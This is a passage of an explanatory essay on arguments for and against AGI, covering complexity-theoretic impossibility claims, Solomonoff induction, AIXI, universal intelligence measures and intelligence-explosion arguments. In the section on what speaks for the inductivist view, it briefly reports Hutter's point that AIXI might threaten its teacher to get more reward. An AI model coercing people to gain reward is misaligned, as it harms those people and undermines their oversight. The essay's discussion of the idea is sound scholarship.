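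They apply the same reasoning to language, whose mastery they consider both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They argue that conversations depend so much on the speakers' shared knowledge and momentary intentions that engineers have no distribution from which to sample adequate training data. A machine with an inadequate model will make mistakes such as answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or missing a pun.

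Rapaport points out that "cannot" here may mean either that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that no such method is possible. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second, and compare their result to the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. But that proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, whereas they derive none from the assumption that someone has modelled a brain. Most of their evidence is about existing mathematics.

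Landgrebe and Smith consider whether new mathematics could overcome these barriers. Smith told the University at Buffalo that this would take a revolution "of greater significance than the invention of the calculus". Their book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also says that Landgrebe and Smith almost define a complex system as one that nobody can predictively model. That definition would make their second premise trivial, and they would still have to prove that the brain is such a system. But the complex-systems textbook they cite describes these systems as algorithmic.

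Even if nobody ever has a predictive model of the brain, this matters to AGI only if AGI needs one. Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by any method. It emulates the other if it also works in the same way. Many AI researchers, perhaps most, aim only at simulation. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly, though they still don't understand feathers. There is also no generic human brain for engineers to copy. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine would only have to fall within it.

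A model can also be useful without being complete. A balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas, and a description of every atom would only get in the way. Rapaport draws support from a 1985 paper by Brian Cantwell Smith, even though Smith later argued that computers lack judgement. Smith held that all thinking and computation must leave out most of the world, because anyone who tried to take in everything would be unable to act.

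This seems right, and there is an even more direct answer to the point about exponential deviation. Two people whose brains were identical at breakfast would soon differ a great deal, because small differences in what they saw and heard would add up, but neither would become less intelligent. Similarly, a weather simulation becomes useless as a forecast after a few weeks but can go on producing realistic weather. An AGI would have to behave as some competent person might, which is much easier than predicting what one particular person will do.

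Landgrebe and Smith's second argument does not depend on copying the brain. Any AGI would have to act in a world full of complex systems, including other people, and they think it would need exact predictions to do so. For example, they demand the reliability of a mathematical proof from self-driving cars. Rapaport replies that human drivers are not that reliable. People also act on incomplete models and often make mistakes, so a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough.

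The claim about language has fared worst. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible "to even begin to collect" the data for training a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. In July 2023, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood anything. One can still argue that real mastery of language requires understanding, but that argument does not rely on the mathematics of complex systems.

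Rapaport likens Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. His criticism suggests that a different method could achieve AGI, but it does not establish that AGI is feasible, because someone would still have to develop that method.

### The cost of learning from data

The most precise of the three arguments comes from the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they grant for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, so some program behaves like a human and AGI is possible in principle. They argue that finding such a program by machine learning would take astronomical resources.

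Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n². A method whose time grows exponentially soon becomes impractical as inputs get larger. For an input of 100 bits, 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰, compared with 10,000 for n².

The authors imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with something that a human might do in it. Her data are free of errors, she may use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and she knows that a suitable program exists. The program must fit into her computer's memory, so its length may not exceed some number K. It must also satisfy this condition:

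Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from the distribution, n is the length of its description in bits, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that rate by only a small margin, ε(n). This margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with a probability that meets the same kind of lower limit.

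The "Ingenia theorem" is that this problem is intractable. The proof is a reduction, which means it shows how to turn a fast solution to this problem into a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives samples that each pair a string of bits, x, with a single bit, y. The solver is promised that one of two things is true and has to determine which. Either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y from x, or no program of that length does more than negligibly better than a coin toss.

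The two cases are so far apart that telling them apart sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for all the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone has found them. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, although nobody has proved it. The reduction then goes like this:

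1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method, M.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and give M the samples.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If it does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

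If a perfect program exists, M will very probably find a program that does better than chance in one of its attempts. If none does, there is no better-than-chance program for M to find. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast method can do that, M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They predict that rigorous tests will keep exposing differences between these systems and people. They also conclude that AGI cannot be inevitable, because a search is guaranteed to succeed in practice only if there is a tractable way to do it.

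The flaw is in the second step of the reduction. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D first means the distribution of human behaviour, then any distribution that a program can sample from quickly. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on Hirahara's samples without any contradiction. Requiring M to learn from every such distribution repairs the logic, but the theorem is then about learning in general. It shows only that computers can quickly run some functions that they cannot quickly learn. Computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

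Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so one could replace "human-like AI" with "classifying ImageNet photographs" throughout and prove that this task is intractable too. Yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. One could even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The mistake is like calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its type are NP-hard, even though many puzzles of that type are easy to solve.

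Van Rooij and colleagues' own assumptions lead to the same conclusion. They grant that a program for human-like behaviour exists. A "learning method" that ignored the data and printed this program would immediately solve Ingenia's problem for the human distribution, as long as K was large enough. Nobody knows what the program is, but a problem is tractable if a fast method exists, even if no one has found it. Ingenia's problem can therefore be intractable only if a single method has to handle many different distributions.

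Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured, so the theorem cannot be saved by claiming that it is almost arbitrary. People playing chess, for example, make moves that the rules allow. Requiring that a program can sample the distribution quickly does not save the theorem either, because some distributions that meet this requirement produce gibberish that no human would.

A more promising way to repair the argument would be to find some part of human behaviour that cannot be learned. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, perhaps including ones used in cryptography, whose outputs are extremely hard to predict from examples. But learning may become much easier if the training data include the written working. If the data omit something essential, such as a secret key, the machine will fail, but so would any human who had not seen the key.

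Any repair to the proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some patterns over others before it sees any data. No method is best for all possible data, but a method whose bias suits the data can learn quickly. This is partly why convolutional networks are good at recognising photographs. A method could therefore be useless on Hirahara's samples and still learn human behaviour, although inductive bias is not the error in the proof, as Guerzhoy himself says. Children presumably have a very strong inductive bias that helps them learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples.

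Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. He doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

In his taxonomy of the same year, Guerzhoy adds an argument from natural history. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that can talk. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either the usual assumption about NP is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a good reply to the claim that no feasible process could lead to human-level intelligence. It is less effective against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not work by imitating samples of human behaviour. Evolution also took billions of years, so its success does not show that engineers could achieve the same result in a few decades.

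### Which of these arguments need a thick concept

The Ingenia theorem is the clearest counterexample to Negarestani's claim that pessimism comes from a thick concept of rationality. Van Rooij and colleagues require only that a machine's behaviour be human-like slightly more often than chance, and their proof has no premise about understanding, judgement or care, so someone with a very thin concept of rationality could accept all of it. The proof fails, but it is still a counterexample, because people can be pessimists for bad reasons. Negarestani could suggest that a richer view of the mind attracted van Rooij and colleagues to their conclusion, since they complain that AI gives us "distorted and impoverished images of ourselves". But that would explain only their motives, because their argument does not depend on such a view.

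Lucas's argument does not need a thick concept either, and Penrose's brings one in only when he says what the machine's failure means.

Whether Landgrebe and Smith's argument needs a thick or a thin concept of rationality depends on why they think only an emulation of the brain could achieve human-level AI. A thin concept is enough if their reason is that nothing else could perform the required tasks, but they need a thick one if their reason is that a machine that performed them differently would not really be intelligent. As machines get better at conversation without any model of the brain, the argument has to rely more on the second reason.

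Negarestani's own argument from Gödel needs a thick concept of rationality. A machine could predict well and choose effective means to its goals even if it could never prove that its methods were correct. That inability is a failure of rationality only if a rational being must be able to justify its own methods. Negarestani says in Glass Bead that he wants to challenge the inductivists "in terms of their own assumptions", but they do not assume that rationality requires this.

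## The inductivist optimists' case: intelligence is prediction in the service of goals

Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised the idealised agent AIXI, attributes much of the dispute between AGI optimists and pessimists to the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence, which has led to "endless circular and often fruitless arguments" (Hutter 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*). He thus traced the problem to the concepts five years before Negarestani's 2017 essay did, and his remedy was a thin concept exact enough to prove theorems about.

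On this concept, an intelligent agent learns from experience to predict what will happen, then does whatever it expects will best achieve its goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. They are optimists only in that they think machines can do both better than people, and they expect the result to be a catastrophe. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, goes further in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) and treats prediction as fundamental to life as well as to intelligence.

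### Carnap's degree of confirmation

Carnap tried to make induction as exact as deduction. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he treated the degree to which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h as a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the logical relation between them. To calculate it, one first gives every possible state of the world a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. If m(e) is the total weight of the states in which e is true, then

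c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e)

For example, if the states where e is true have a total weight of 0.4, and the states where both e and h are true have a total weight of 0.3, then e confirms h to degree 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The result depends entirely on the initial weights. One of Carnap's choices leads to a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had already derived: after n black ravens and no others, the probability that the next raven is black is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 black ravens this is 1,001/1,002, which seems reasonable. But Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that under such rules, the hypothesis that all ravens are black can remain very improbable. If there are a million ravens, the hypothesis has a probability of only 1,001/1,000,001, about 0.1%, after we see 1,000 black ones. If there are infinitely many, its probability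 stays at zero however many black ones we see.

This happens because the rule spreads belief evenly over all possible proportions of black ravens, so a proportion of exactly 100% gets no extra weight. Carnap accepted the result because he thought scientists could manage with predictions about the next few cases. Rathmanner and Hutter reject it, and they are surely right that a thousand black ravens should leave us more confident than the rule allows.

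### Solomonoff's mixture of programs

Ray Solomonoff attended Carnap's course at the University of Chicago. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) reports that he wanted a completely general theory of induction without the shortcomings of Carnap's. He treated every inductive problem as one of continuing a sequence of symbols. The symbols might record the colours of ravens, the positions of a planet or the letters of an English text.

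Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the initial weights on the lengths of computer programs. The idea requires a measure of simplicity, which people now call Kolmogorov complexity after Andrei Kolmogorov, who arrived at it independently a few years later. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a computer print x:

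K(x) = min {length(p) : U(p) = x}

Here p is a program and U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. A string of a thousand 9s has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A thousand digits chosen at random almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the digits.

The number depends on the choice of U, but only up to a constant. A program for one universal computer will run on another with an interpreter in front of it, so switching computers adds at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. This constant may be very large if someone designs a strange computer for the purpose, and there is no agreed definition of a natural computer.

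In the modern form of Solomonoff's prediction, an imaginary universal computer takes an endless series of coin tosses as its program, and M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the probability. M(x) is the sum of these probabilities over all programs whose output begins with x. Adding bits that don't affect the output does not make a separate program. Having seen x, one predicts that the next symbol will be 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

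A toy example with three hypotheses shows how this works. Suppose "always 1" has a weight of 1/8, as if its program were three bits long, "fair coin" has 1/16, and "alternate, starting with 1" has 1/32. After each symbol, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the symbol. Its next prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current weights.

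| Seen so far | Always 1 | Fair coin | Alternate | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0.750 |
| 1, 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0 | 0.944 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/8 | 1/128 | 0 | 0.971 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/8 | 1/256 | 0 | 0.985 |

The second 1 eliminates "alternate", and "fair coin" loses half its weight with each digit. After four 1s, "always 1" has weight 32/256 and "fair coin" has 1/256, so "always 1" holds 32/33 of the total. The probability of another 1 is therefore 32/33 × 1 + 1/33 × 1/2 = 65/66, or about 0.985. A 0 would then eliminate "always 1" and leave only "fair coin".

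Unlike Laplace's rule, the mixture gives the exact generalisation "always 1" a positive weight from the start, so evidence can confirm it. Solomonoff's full mixture does this for every hypothesis a computer can express.

Inductivists can account for abduction in the same way. Adams and Leverrier had to think of an unseen planet to explain the orbit of Uranus. Solomonoff's mixture already includes a program for a solar system with an eighth planet, along with programs for every other computable solar system, so the predictor does not need to invent new hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter present this as a solution to the problem of new hypotheses. A theory constructed to fit the data is weighted by its simplicity, and one that merely lists the data gets very little weight. But critics of universal induction strongly question whether a real machine could find the right hypothesis among so many.

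### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor learns any computable pattern, including patterns that are partly random. The argument is easiest to follow when the true sequence is not random at all. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a short proof for any mixture in which the true hypothesis has an initial weight of w:

1. The true hypothesis gives the actual sequence a probability of 1. The mixture must therefore give it a probability of at least w, however long the sequence gets.
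2. The probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities that it gave to each symbol in turn.
3. If the mixture gave a symbol the probability p, its error was 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p.
4. Adding up the errors for all the symbols therefore gives a total of at most ln(1/w).

In the toy mixture, the three weights add up to 7/32, so "always 1" starts with a share of 4/7. If the sequence is all 1s, the total error cannot exceed ln(7/4), or about 0.56. The actual errors, 0.143 + 0.25 + 0.056 + ..., add up to about 0.51.

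The general theorem covers any sequence drawn from a computable probability distribution μ. With b standing for each possible next symbol and E for the average over sequences drawn from μ, it states that

Σₜ E[ Σ_b (M(b | past) − μ(b | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + c

where c is a constant. The left side is the total expected squared difference between Solomonoff's probabilities and the true ones, added up over an infinite future. Since the total is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero. The bound is proportional to the complexity of the true distribution, so simple patterns cost less to learn. If the shortest description of μ is 100 bits long, the total is at most about 69 plus the constant.

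Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π, while its odd-numbered digits are random. Solomonoff's predictor will eventually give probabilities close to 1/2 for the random digits and close to 0 or 1 for the digits of π, even without advance information that π is involved.

This result is remarkable because it doesn't require assuming that the future resembles the past in any particular respect, though it does require assuming that the source is computable. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so a predictor could do well for a million symbols and then make several bad mistakes.

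### Compression and prediction

A good predictor is also a good compressor. If a predictor gives a symbol the probability p, there is a coding method that stores the symbol in about log₂(1/p) bits. In the toy mixture after four 1s, another 1 has a probability of 65/66 and costs only 0.02 bits, while a 0 would cost about 6 bits. Storing a hundred 1s in this way takes about 0.8 bits in total, instead of 100, since the mixture's probability for the whole string is a little over 4/7. (In practice one rounds up to a whole number of bits at the end.)

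A compressor can also be used to predict. For each possible continuation of a text, one can measure how much it adds to the size of the compressed file. The continuation that adds least is the most probable under the compressor's model. Similarly, M(x) is roughly 2 to the power of −K(x), because the shortest program that prints x contributes most to the sum.

In 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing text from Wikipedia, reasoning that a program would have to find the regularities in human knowledge to do it well. He wrote that compressing well is "closely related" to predicting well and ultimately to acting intelligently. This is a weaker claim than the one Negarestani attributes to him, that general intelligence is data compression. A compressor has no goals and doesn't act on its predictions, so a theory of intelligent action needs more than compression.

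### AIXI and the measure of intelligence

AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictor with the maximisation of expected utility. It interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle it acts and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. To choose an action, AIXI

1. takes every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, given its own past actions, and discards those that do not fit the history so far;
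2. gives each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length;
3. works out, for each possible action, what rewards would follow up to the end of its life if it also made the best choice at every later step;
4. takes the average of the total reward over all the programs, according to their weights, and picks the action with the highest average.

Suppose AIXI has one cycle left, and only two programs fit its history. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button. The other is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the right button. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the expected rewards are 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 for the right, and AIXI presses the left one. If the longer program gave a reward of 5, the right button would have an expected reward of 1, and AIXI would press that one.

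Hutter gives deduction no special place in this design. He regards it as the limiting case of induction in which probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1, and he conjectures that AIXI would learn to reason logically if logic helped it gain reward. He also uses this view to answer Lucas and Penrose, whose argument from Gödel's theorem he thinks wrongly treats minds as infallible deductive machines.

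Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the same ideas into a measure. They collected informal definitions of intelligence and concluded that most come down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ ranges over all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits. Simple environments therefore matter most, but there are infinitely many others, and a high score requires doing reasonably well in a great many of them.

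The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can only play chess. An agent that just records which actions have brought rewards scores higher. But it fails in an environment that gives rewards only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, so an agent that also remembers its last action scores higher still. An agent that looks several steps ahead can do even better, for example by giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

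AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score follows from the definition and is not independent evidence that the definition captures intelligence. To support the definition, Legg and Hutter rely on the informal definitions and on the fact that anything with a very high score would plainly be a powerful and flexible machine.

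### Ideal agents and limited computers

Nobody can run AIXI. To find the complexity of a string, one would have to test every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of these programs run for a very long time without printing the string, and there is no general method for telling which never will. One can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that print x. The total gets as close to M(x) as one likes, but one never knows how close it is.

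Planning would be impractical even if prediction were practical. With only two possible actions and two possible responses in each cycle, the next 50 cycles could go about 10³⁰ ways. Hutter devised a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, but he concedes that it too is computationally intractable.

If being rational means acting as AIXI would, then no machine or person is rational, because this seemingly undemanding concept sets a standard that nothing can meet. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had already made this complaint about perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the best action at every instant even though working out that action takes time. They considered three alternatives.

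A calculatively rational agent eventually works out the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program like this chooses the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality requires the agent to find the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. But deciding what to think about also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.

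Russell and Subramanian preferred bounded optimality, which applies to programs instead of individual actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better in its environment. They applied the idea to an automated mail-sorting facility. In a simplified version of their example, a parcel arrives every second. One program reads every address correctly but takes three seconds, so it misses two parcels out of three. Another takes less than a second and is right 90% of the time. The second program is much better on this machine, but the first would be better on a machine three times as fast.

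Bounded optimality solves the problem of an impossible standard, because a given machine can run only finitely many programs and at least one of them must be the best. It also keeps the concept thin, since Russell and Subramanian say that what counts about an agent is what it does, not "whether it thinks at all". But it no longer defines general intelligence, because even a pocket calculator has a best possible program for its hardware and its job. A definition of AGI based on bounded optimality must also specify a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter do, and a powerful enough machine. Someone would still have to find the best program, and the definition doesn't guarantee that anyone can.

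### What speaks for the view

The inductivists' theory is much more precise than anything the pessimists have offered. Larson's critics complained that nobody has made clear what abduction is, and there is no formula for judgement or care. By contrast, the theory determines every action AIXI takes once someone has chosen a universal computer, a set of possible actions and observations, and a lifespan. People can therefore prove things about AIXI, including things that embarrass its supporters. Hutter raises the possibility that AIXI would threaten its teacher to get more reward. Its choice rule counts against this only if the threat would reduce its later reward.

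A precise measure can still be wrong, and the weights in particular are open to challenge. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Without that principle, there is no obvious reason to count a 10-bit environment 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

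The theory is also neutral between species. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots, and theirs depends only on an agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives. Dreyfus and Searle both thought that something about human beings, whether their bodies or the causal powers of their brains, was important to intelligence or understanding. An inductivist can reply that a creature with a completely different body and brain might be better than we are at achieving its goals, and that denying its intelligence would be parochial.

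Because of this neutrality, people might do worse than some fairly simple learning programs in the abstract environments that make up the sum. Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the sense organs. A machine could be an AGI without a particularly high score, or have a high score without being able to hold a conversation. So even if the measure captures a kind of intelligence, it does not measure how close a machine is to being an AGI.

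The third reason is that the approach has led to methods that work. The statistician Jorma Rissanen based his minimum description length principle on Solomonoff's work. Statisticians who follow the principle choose the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and others published an approximation of AIXI that combined a data-compression method with a search through possible futures. The program learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

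Hutter wrote the following year that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s in this way, and he thought a variant of this program could do it. In 2020 DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded, announced an agent that beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set. Hutter was right that general trial-and-error learning could go this far. But DeepMind's agent used deep neural networks and was not a variant of his program, so its success supports his general approach to intelligence more than his particular formula.

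### Language models as approximations of Solomonoff prediction

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Training adjusts the model to minimise its average loss, which is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This average is also the length per token of the text when the model is used to compress it. Some researchers have therefore suggested that language models succeed because they approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

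Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, try to prove it. They construct a program, containing a trained language model and a compressed version of a text x, that prints x and then continues it. This program contributes to M(x), as do similar programs that use different random seeds, so their combined weight is a lower bound on M(x). As training reduces the loss, the compressed text gets shorter, the weights increase and the bound moves closer to M(x).

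The proof establishes less than the title suggests. Any compressor, including those used to zip files, gives a lower bound on M(x) in the same way. Wan and Mei also leave the model's parameters out of the program's length by building them into the universal computer. A computer with billions of trained parameters built in is the sort of biased machine that Rathmanner and Hutter wanted to exclude. Finally, a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and lower bounds on the numerator and denominator are not enough to estimate it.

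Solomonoff's problem also differs from the one that language models solve, because his predictor continues a single sequence, whereas a language model learns from a collection of separate texts. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that joining the texts into one long string would make their order part of the data, so the predictor would also learn any sorting. Young instead mixes Solomonoff predictors based on different universal computers and uses the collection of texts to update their weights. The mixture's total excess error is bounded by an amount that depends on the complexity of whatever produced the texts, so its average per text falls towards zero as the collection grows. Young also proves that every such mixture is equivalent to some ordinary Solomonoff predictor. Learning from a collection of texts therefore requires no new principle, at least for a predictor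 with unlimited computing power.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits produced by a known set of 177,591 short programs. They compared the models' predictions with those of a simple rule that, much like Laplace's rule, counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than log₂(10), or about 3.32, bits behind it, for the same reason that the total error in the convergence theorem has a limit.

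All 26 models fell further behind than that. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting rule, the median was 36.5 bits behind and the worst was 128 bits behind. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

The test is good evidence against the idea that training a model to predict text automatically produces something like Solomonoff's mixture. It is less decisive about the three best models, because a mixture that gave the counting rule a weight between about 1/8,000 and 1/128 would also settle at 7 to 13 bits behind, and Solomonoff's theory does not fix the weight at 0.1. Zenil and colleagues also make an exception for newer systems, including Fable and Astra, which they say are no longer purely statistical because they also build explicit models, such as programs or equations. They consider these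 systems better, though still limited, candidates for higher forms of induction.

The inductivist case does not depend on language models approximating Solomonoff's predictor, because prediction and the pursuit of goals could be enough for general intelligence even if the best predictors people can build work entirely differently. But the convergence theorem is about Solomonoff's mixture, so if language models do not approximate that mixture, the theorem does not guarantee that they will learn every computable pattern.

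## Whether a thin concept makes superintelligence inevitable

The inductivists' theorems describe ideal predictors, and none of them implies that anyone will ever build an AGI. Negarestani nevertheless says that on a thin concept of rationality AGI is inevitable and must arrive as superintelligence. Something like the following argument would lead from the concept to that forecast:

1. Intelligence is a single quantity, which a system can have more or less of.
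2. General intelligence is a large amount of this quantity and needs no ingredient that simpler systems lack.
3. The quantity rises with computing power, data and better methods, and people will keep supplying all three.
4. Once machines are good enough at designing machines, they make it rise faster.
5. Nothing stops the rise near the human level.

The second step follows from the thin concept. If intelligence is good prediction that serves goals, a physicist is more intelligent than a mouse because she can predict more and reach more goals, and she needs no further faculty. The concept also removes one reason to doubt the fifth step, since progress can't stall for lack of care or understanding if intelligence doesn't require them. But the third and fourth steps are claims about computers, research and people's behaviour, which no definition of rationality could establish. The first step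 seems to be part of the concept, but some philosophers accept a thin definition of intelligence and deny that intelligence so defined is a single quantity.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The fourth step comes from I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Alan Turing. In a 1965 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

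This does not quite follow. A machine that is better at design than any human can presumably improve on what humans designed, including itself, but the improvements might shrink. If the first new machine gains 10 points on some scale, the next gains 5, and each later gain is half the one before, every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity* (2010). He wrote "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

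1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers addressed the possibility that each improvement would be smaller than the last by proposing that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. If this proportionality thesis is true, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 73 such steps, intelligence would have grown a thousandfold.

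A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers's examples include disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention. By "before long" he meant within centuries. He concludes that superintelligence will arrive unless a defeater prevents it, which is a much weaker claim than that it is inevitable. To show that AI is coming, he argued mainly that engineers could eventually emulate a brain, and that they should be able to match what evolution did without a designer. He did not rely on a theory of induction.

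### Whether intelligence has a scale

Intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a quantity, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that it is. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is as thin a definition as Legg and Hutter's. But there are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula could give it a very different score.

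Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people also do well only in a narrow range of conditions. We can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we would achieve almost none of our goals at the bottom of the sea. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than us at others, with no fact about whether AI or humans are more intelligent overall.

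If they are right, the thin concept doesn't supply even the first step of the argument. Legg and Hutter's measure does give every agent a single number, but only by weighting simpler environments more heavily. That number also cannot exceed 1, so it could not keep doubling for long.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a related problem that arises even within one domain. To say that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down, one needs a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. To call one system "twice as intelligent" as another, one also needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

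Optimists have two good replies. One relies on the definition of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence* (2014), which requires a machine to outperform people in virtually every domain. One can check this domain by domain without adding up the results. If a machine is better than every human at chess, chemistry, translation and everything else people care about, nobody needs to know how to weight chess against chemistry.

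The other reply, from Chalmers himself, is that the argument works with any ability that amplifies itself. The obvious candidate is the ability to do AI research. A machine that is better at AI research can build a successor that is better still, whether or not general intelligence exists.

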